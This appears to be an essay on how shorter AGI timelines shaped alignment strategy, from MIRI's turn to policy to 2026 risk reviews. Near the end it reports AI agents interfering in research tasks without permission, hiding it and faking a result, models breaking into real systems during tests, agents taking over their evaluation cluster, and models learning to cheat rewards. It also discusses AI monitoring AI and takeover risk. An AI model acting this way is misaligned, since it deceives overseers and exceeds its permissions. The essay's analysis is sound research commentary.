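Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On April 1, 2022, he announced in the title of an essay that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". A colleague explained, with his approval, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep making small improvements to humanity's chances without having to believe that they would succeed. Some readers thought this amounted to giving up,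 while one said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment.

Not all of his colleagues were as pessimistic. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance that things would go badly at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin*. He thought alignment was possible, and that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compared the missing ideas to a very simple change that made neural networks work much better. For decades, most networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid at each unit, which made deep networks hard to train. Its replacement, called ReLU, just turns negative numbers into zero, but it took researchers a long time to find.

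He thought alignment researchers would run out of time before they found their equivalent. By his estimate, two years after the leading developer could destroy the world with AI, five others could do it too. Even if the most powerful companies all held back, hardware and algorithms would keep improving, and weaker groups would gain the same ability later. To stop this, someone would have to use a safe AI for what he called a pivotal act, something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building an unsafe one. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, which he didn't recommend but used to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

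A technical solution also had to work the first time it was used on a system powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to fix a failure. Researchers could test weaker systems and fix what went wrong, but safe behavior in those tests would have to carry over to conditions nobody could safely test. Yudkowsky expected some problems, such as an AI deliberately appearing more trustworthy than it is, to show up only at high levels of ability.

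Losing the chance to retry can matter more than losing decades. If each serious attempt has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99% with fifty attempts. Yudkowsky thought that a time limit or having only one try would each be a terrifying challenge by historical standards, even without the other. So a forecast of AGI in 2060 would have made him less pessimistic, but probably not optimistic.

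### MIRI turns to policy

In 2023 MIRI's top priority became persuading governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, and it saw public communication as a way to do this. It kept some technical research but expected to give it a lower priority. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

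MIRI stopped trying to speed up the solution (raise s) and started trying to slow down AGI (lower a). In the earlier example, AGI takes 10 years on average, and the solution takes at least 15 years, plus another 15 on average. We can add a treaty to this example that makes AGI impossible for a fixed period while alignment research continues as before. After that period, AGI arrives at its old rate.

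| Length of the halt | Chance that the solution comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 10 years | 24% |
| 20 years | 57% |

If the solution needs at least fifteen years, a ten-year halt would end before it could be ready, and would only shorten the period in which AGI could be built without it. A twenty-year halt would cover that minimum and leave five more years for the solution to arrive. This is presumably why MIRI (2024) hoped in its April newsletter that governments would stop frontier development for "a very long time". The example ignores the possibility that developers would use the halt to accumulate chips and ideas, in which case AGI might follow quickly once the halt ended.

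MIRI said it made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope of influencing governments. It had always known how hard an international agreement would be, and until recently had thought a technical solution more likely despite the lack of progress. But the public took the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking participants for their probability of doom.

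A staff member named Lisa disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI had the greater advantage in research in the medium to long term, and that government advisers and AI companies lacked solid technical arguments more than they lacked public appeals. She also expected to achieve more by influencing companies over the next one to three years than by hoping for substantial regulation.

Soares and Yudkowsky had come to think that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment at all. By the end of 2024, MIRI was saying that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

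### How much of this was due to timelines?

Shorter timelines alone were not enough to end MIRI's hope of a technical solution. When its timelines shortened in 2017, MIRI expanded its research. It began scaling that research back in late 2020, after three years of little progress, and made policy its priority only after the public response to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The failed research and the new chance to influence policy both fit these dates better than the change in MIRI's forecasts does.

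But the deadline made slow progress count as failure. A group that expected AGI in 2070 could have kept working on a theory it still had some hope in, but Soares didn't think his group had time to. Short timelines and the failed research each made the other matter more, so their effects can't be separated.

Some of the pessimism was also much older. According to his colleague, Soares gave only a 5% chance in 2014 that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose to at least 10% for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he found the leading figures in AI cooperative and well informed. It fell again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. These changes followed his opinion of the people involved, not his timelines. Similarly, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, found that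 the case in a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares rests on three unsettled questions, none of them directly about when advanced AI will arrive: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could really defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

The wealth of MIRI's competitors would have been a problem on almost any timeline. A single training run of GPT-3 cost around $5 million, most of MIRI's budget for a year, and the companies could easily spend far more. After AlphaGo, a LessWrong user had also pointed out that a safety-minded developer is at a disadvantage because it has to choose a design it can make safe, while its rivals choose whatever works best. In late 2021, Yudkowsky said he had a few machine learning ideas he wanted to try, but they needed large, secret projects staffed with trustworthy people, and he didn't know where to find one or how to create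 one.

Another commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalled that MIRI's researchers once expected one AI project to leap far ahead of all the others. Such a lead would have offset the handicap, because the leader could build a safe system much less efficient than the best possible one and still have time to use it. If many companies advance together by scaling up similar models, an inefficient safe system is just slower than its competitors. So the rise of scaling weakened MIRI's plan partly by making a sudden, large lead by one project less likely, as well as by bringing AGI closer.

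MIRI's experience is good evidence that its own approach was too slow, but much weaker evidence about other approaches, because it had deliberately avoided the methods most alignment researchers were using. Its leaders thought those researchers were mostly working on problems that missed the real difficulty. This judgment, more than the failure of their own project, led them to conclude that nobody would find a solution in time, rather than just that MIRI wouldn't.

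### Was it a bad plan anyway?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, thinks all this puts too much weight on technical difficulty. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argues that MIRI's plan around 2013 to build a world-changing safe AI was a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be easy. His objection would therefore apply even though the plan's defenders could say it was worth trying because nobody knew then how hard alignment would be.

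His main argument is that a small team could never be confident it had found all of what he calls illegible safety problems, dangers that are hard to recognize or to explain to others. The team would therefore be reckless to switch its AI on, but if it was careful and never did, the work would be pointless. He had made a version of this argument in 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, where he asked why one team should expect to have complete and correct answers to so many philosophical problems when past attempts at such problems had gone so badly.

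Dai also objects that MIRI was relying on its own untested theory of ethics, that success would have given a few people enormous power, and that most of the world would not have agreed to this if asked. He thinks the plan also encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention. If he is right, trying to build safe AI first made dangerous AI arrive sooner.

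The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued the other side, partly as a devil's advocate. He doubted that DeepMind's founders saw MIRI as a competitor. Yudkowsky did introduce one of them to an important investor, but this was separate from any plan to build an AI, since either could have happened without the other. Byrnes accepted that Dai's other objections described terrible problems, but he thought any project to build superintelligence would have them, including a large international one. As he understood it, MIRI had always argued that its plan was very bad but every alternative was worse, and listing the plan's faults doesn't refute that.

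Habryka questioned whether MIRI ever meant to take over the world with an AI it built. He had talked regularly with its researchers for about a decade, and they had mostly discussed solving alignment, building up a research field and improving the judgment of whoever would make the big decisions. After rereading the old debates, he agreed that some people had argued for just building such an AI. He also recalled Shulman predicting, in about 2011, that a small team would have the advantage of being able to abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. Habryka thought MIRI had done exactly that in 2020.

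This only partly answers Dai. MIRI stopped when its research wasn't working and it had no AGI to switch on. Stopping would have been much harder with a finished AGI and a rival six months behind. Shorter timelines make the problem worse by giving a team less time to look for hidden dangers and more reason to gamble. But Dai's objections about power and consent would apply just as much if AGI were a century away.

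As an alternative, Dai had proposed delaying AI while using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, who would work on alignment once they grew up. Byrnes replied that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe, so having more of them might just bring the same outcome sooner. The proposal would also take more serial time than almost anything MIRI tried. A child conceived in 2011, when Dai was arguing for it, would still be in high school in 2026.

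## What did those who still expected a technical solution reply?

Most alignment researchers were using methods MIRI had rejected, and many of them kept working after their timelines shortened. They argued that AGI built from familiar parts would be easier to prepare for, and that AI could take over much of the alignment research. Some thought AGI would be safer if it came early.

### Practicing on current models

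In November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on *prosaic* AGI, his term for AGI built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that developers could build AGI this way, and that researchers could start preparing at once because they already had similar systems to practice on.

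Nobody knew the details of such an AGI, but Christiano argued that this mattered less than it might seem, because researchers could bet on the most likely design. If that design had a 25% chance of being right, knowing the correct design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

Shorter timelines make methods for prosaic AGI more likely to fit the AGI that developers build, though they made MIRI's theory less likely to fit it. In the earlier race example, a solution that takes 30 years on average comes first 54% of the time if AGI takes 35 years on average, and 25% of the time if AGI takes 10. Suppose, for illustration, that methods developed on current models have a 30% chance of working on the later AGI and an 80% chance of working on the earlier one. The chance of having a usable solution in time is then slightly higher with the earlier AGI, at 20% compared with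 16%.

In 2016 nobody had an alignment method ready to use on AGI, and Christiano doubted that having AGI to study would supply the missing ideas. He thought that if prosaic AGI arrived the next day, things would probably be fine, but with an unreasonably high chance of a very bad outcome.

Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. Christiano replied that it's very hard to be confident that no solution exists, because that means ruling out every approach anyone might think of. He added that if the MIRI researchers were right, people needed to know as early as possible, since they would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

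Anthropic made a similar case for practical research in *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, six days before GPT-4 came out. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they thought AI might equal people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. The essay argues that safety researchers need to experiment on the most advanced models, because some dangers may appear only near human level and some safety methods don't work on small models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself by judging its own answers against written principles.

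The drawback of this approach is that a company has to build or obtain the most advanced models to study them. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of speeding up the technology it was worried about. It had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards.

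That restraint has been hard to keep up. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz goes through complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin says the latest version of the company's safety policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. He also objects to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Anyone who believes this has a safety reason to keep up with every competitor, however fast they go.

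Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer, shows the same difficulty. Christiano helped invent it at OpenAI, and it is probably the most widely used product of alignment research. It also made chatbots good enough to release. Neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton credits it with giving OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. Anthropic argues that RLHF was real safety research because later methods built on it. That can be true even if RLHF also brought AGI closer by making ChatGPT possible.

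A more basic problem is that success on current models may not mean much for later ones. Anthropic described three possible worlds: an optimistic one where existing methods are nearly good enough, an intermediate one where alignment takes a major scientific effort, and a pessimistic one where alignment is essentially impossible. It conceded that the pessimistic world might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful AI exists.

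Suppose today's models had a 95% chance of behaving well if alignment is easy and an 85% chance if it is impossible. Their good behavior then multiplies the odds that alignment is easy, rather than impossible, by only 1.12. More tests won't help much if they would turn out well in either case. Researchers need tests whose results would differ between the two cases, such as checks for deception inside a network. This is one reason Anthropic invested in studying how networks work internally.

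Christiano has become less confident in the methods he helped create. In October 2026 he told BetaKit that RLHF was extremely difficult to scale and would probably break down at some point. His nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative in case current methods fail completely. He put its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

### Having AI do the research

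One reply was that alignment research could speed up if AI did most of it. OpenAI announced the most ambitious plan of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment* on July 5, 2023. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, in four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the work, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

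The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast amount of hardware. Other AI systems would help people judge work that they couldn't easily judge alone. The team would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the network. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

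OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to the promised amount. Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

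OpenAI had based its promise on the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Even if it had kept that promise, the promised amount would be only about 0.25% of the company's computing power by mid-2027, assuming the total tripled every year.

The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it never had the resources to try the full plan. Its fate is therefore better evidence of how a company divides chips between safety research and products than of whether AI can do alignment research.

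If the plan did work, it could undo the effect of shorter timelines. If AI multiplies both rates in the simple race, s for the solution and a for AGI, by the same factor k,

P(solution first) = ks / (ks + ka) = s / (s + a).

If AGI and alignment research speed up by the same factor, the chance that a solution comes first does not change. For example, if the average wait for AGI falls from 35 years to 10 and alignment research also becomes 3.5 times as fast, the average wait for a solution falls from 30 years to about 8.6, and its chance of coming first stays at 54%.

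AI might even shorten the serial steps that extra people can't, since a researcher who thinks ten times as fast might get through them sooner. If AI couldn't shorten those steps, it would help much less. In the example where a solution takes at least 15 years, speeding up only the rest of the work by 3.5 times raises the chance of a solution arriving before AGI from 9% to 16%.

How much AI helps alignment research also depends on whether it brings AGI closer. Suppose AGI is ten years away, and in the last year AI makes alignment research ten times as fast. Researchers then do 19 years' worth of work instead of 10. But if the same AI also makes the remaining work on AGI ten times as fast, the last year shrinks to about five weeks, and researchers are back to 10 years' worth of work.

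In February 2023, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this estimate covers only capabilities, and there seems to be no similar one for alignment. Alignment research may well be speeding up less, because AI has improved most at tasks with a clear measure of success, and it's much easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a model is hiding something.

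### Can people trust the helpers?

An AI that does alignment research has to be aligned well enough to do it honestly. OpenAI recognized this, so it wanted to start with a system at roughly human level. People could still check much of that system's work, and it could then help align a somewhat more capable successor, which could help align the next.

Yudkowsky has objected to similar ideas from Christiano. He expects training to produce systems that mostly do what their makers want but also have strange flaws, and he doubts that a long chain of such systems would end in a reliable one. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its alignment, the chance that alignment survives ten generations is about 60%. The plan would need either very few steps or a way to catch and repair errors.

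Some evidence from 2026 suggests that this is already a practical problem. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes simulations in which AI agents worked on research tasks. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Once, it changed files to make an experiment appear to work when the treatment being tested had never been applied. The researchers chose their scenarios to find failures and ran each model only 20 times, so the results don't show how often this happens in normal work. But a fake result like this in alignment research could lead people to trust a method that doesn't work.

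Companies are also starting to depend on AI to check AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This second search found the same four cases and no others that were similar or worse. No group of people could read 9.2 million transcripts in a reasonable time, so Anthropic had little choice but to trust Claude with most of the reading.

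The plan still isn't hopeless, because people can plant known problems and see whether an AI reviewer finds them, or have several different models check the same work. These methods work best when the models don't all share a flaw or cooperate to hide it.

### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

Altman also wrote in his post that he and many of his colleagues thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff, which surprised many people who worried about short timelines. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, quotes him as saying that short timelines would make coordination easier and would probably lead to a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

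He seems to have meant that AGI is more dangerous if it arrives when computing is cheap and plentiful, because its developers could run a huge number of copies right away. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a ten-year delay would let them run 16 times as many copies for the same money. If AGI arrived while computing was scarce, they would have to wait for more chips, and everyone else would have longer to study the early systems and correct mistakes.

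This argument fits well with the hope that AI will do the alignment research. If AI helpers make researchers ten times as productive, one more year with nearly human-level AI produces as much research as ten years without it. Someone who believes this could reasonably accept an earlier AGI in return for a slower takeoff.

But short timelines might not lead to a slow takeoff. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that if AGI came very soon, companies would still be spending far less on computing than they could. That would also be an overhang, because they could scale up quickly afterward. The same commenter distinguished between two ways for AGI to take ten years. If everyone stops working on it for a decade, chips get cheaper while nobody uses them for AGI, and the eventual jump could be large. If developers keep working and AGI turns out to be hard, they use the better chips as they appear.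 Altman's argument therefore supports avoiding a long pause much more strongly than it supports hurrying.

Later spending on chips also fits the argument poorly. Altman went on to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the computing power available when AGI arrives. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion asked why someone worried about an overhang would do that, and some suspected he was justifying what he already wanted to do. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include similar investments, with deals for $500 billion in computing power and a team to design its own chips.

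A partial defense is that chips that companies already use for training and for serving customers aren't a hidden reserve that would let someone suddenly train a far larger model. Building more of them therefore makes a sudden jump in training less likely. But a company that develops AGI could stop serving some of its customers and use those chips to run copies of the AGI, so more chips also increase how many AI researchers it could put to work overnight.

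Altman's point about coordination had a similar problem. One commenter accepted that short timelines might help coordination, but only if developers were really trying to coordinate well, and thought releasing ChatGPT had made the race worse. Scott Alexander was suspicious of Altman's whole post. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared it to an oil company's promise to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite future time, while changing nothing now. He worried that such a company would keep waiting for final proof of danger that never came.

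Timelines have since become short, but takeoff does not look especially slow. METR's figures suggest that AI is already speeding up its own development. Altman himself said in an interview in India that takeoff was going faster than he had expected, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*.

### Would slowing down be any quicker?

MIRI turned to policy partly because research seemed too slow, but laws and treaties also take time. Suppose a treaty to halt dangerous AI takes at least five years to negotiate, and on average ten years more than that. These numbers are as uncertain as the ones for research.

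| Chance of arriving before AGI | AGI takes 35 years on average | AGI takes 10 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty (at least 5 years, then 10 more on average) | 67% | 30% |
| Technical solution (at least 15 years, then 15 more on average) | 46% | 9% |

Shorter timelines make both a technical solution and government action less likely to arrive in time, but they hurt the slower project more. They are a reason to switch to policy only for someone who thinks governments can act sooner than researchers can finish. Someone who expects a technical solution in three years and a treaty in fifteen should favor technical work instead.

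Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thought the safety community had never fairly compared slowing AI down with solving alignment. Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She wasn't sure that slowing down was right, but her first guess was "probably", and she thought it deserved as much effort as alignment.

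Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though they have no formal agreement to avoid them. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organized a moratorium on their own work.

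She also argued that coordination doesn't always require a world government. Her example was that nearly everyone avoids eating sand because it isn't in their interest. If building a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill the people who built it, developers mainly need to understand that. They could agree on when to pause, funders could move money to safer projects, and governments could restrict the supply of chips. She thought people were too quick to treat a short delay as worthless. In the simple race where the solution takes 30 years on average and AGI takes 10, a two-year halt raises the solution's chance of coming first from 25% to 30%.

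Her examples show that people can restrain a profitable technology, but most involve weaker incentives than AI does. The developers of a strep vaccine, for example, didn't think a rival might gain control of the world by making one first. Many AI developers also don't believe their AI would probably kill them, so they don't see building AGI as plainly against their own interests.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that a slowdown could make a later takeover easier by creating overhangs. If governments banned very large training runs for five years while chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates in Cotra's 2020 model, computing power would cost a quarter as much, and better algorithms would reduce the amount needed by a factor of almost six. A training run that would have cost $10 billion would then cost about $440 million. Many more groups could afford it, and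 the richest could make a sudden jump. Algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed, so the real effect could be larger.

This is a good objection to banning only large training runs. It is less convincing against some of Grace's other proposals, such as restricting chip production or moving researchers to safer work, which would slow the trends that create the overhang. Shah's argument also depends on what people do with the extra time. If they find an alignment method during the five years, a faster takeoff afterward might be much less dangerous.

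Scott Alexander had also worried that criticism and voluntary limits might mostly affect the most careful companies and leave reckless ones in the lead. Grace summarized this concern before arguing against the general reluctance to slow down. The concern applies more to appeals to conscience than to rules that bind everyone, which take longer to arrange. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic, whose chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026, has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company as part of "pacing the frontier".

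### How well does alignment work in 2026?

By 2026 outside researchers could start to check whether work on current models was making them safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. But the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

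Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because alignment training or other safeguards worked well. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report, so it is better evidence about weaknesses in Anthropic's case than about the models themselves.

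Anthropic's own wording also shows how much depends on the models being aligned in the first place. The company considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in general and nobody has noticed. If one were, Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

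Safety that comes from limited abilities shows only that dangerous AI hasn't arrived yet. It isn't evidence that a technical solution has been found, and it disappears as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

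Christiano gave a much stronger warning four days later, on November 9, in the first of three public lectures in Toronto. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published the text in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people could no longer stop them. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expected the real chance to be lower, but still "exceptionally high", because companies probably wouldn't go that fast.

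His main worry was that training rewards models for high scores, and that some learn to cheat to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He called the available fixes "promising but partial". In one example he gave, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. The agents were trying to get a good score rather than to take over the world, but he thought their steps resembled those of a real takeover attempt.

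Christiano stressed that any probability here is a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also said he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress keeps accelerating from 50% to about two thirds. If all of the danger came from continued acceleration, that change alone would raise his three-year estimate from 15% to 20%. His warning in November may therefore reflect blunter language as much as a large change of mind.

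Christiano had argued for ten years that researchers could make real progress on ordinary machine learning systems, and he hadn't given up on that work. But he now thought companies should probably slow down at once, while they and governments built the security and institutions needed to stop later if necessary. His September estimate gave an 85% chance of avoiding a catastrophic loss of control for three years. Some of that 85% reflects the possibility that AI won't be capable enough by then, not that anyone will have solved alignment.
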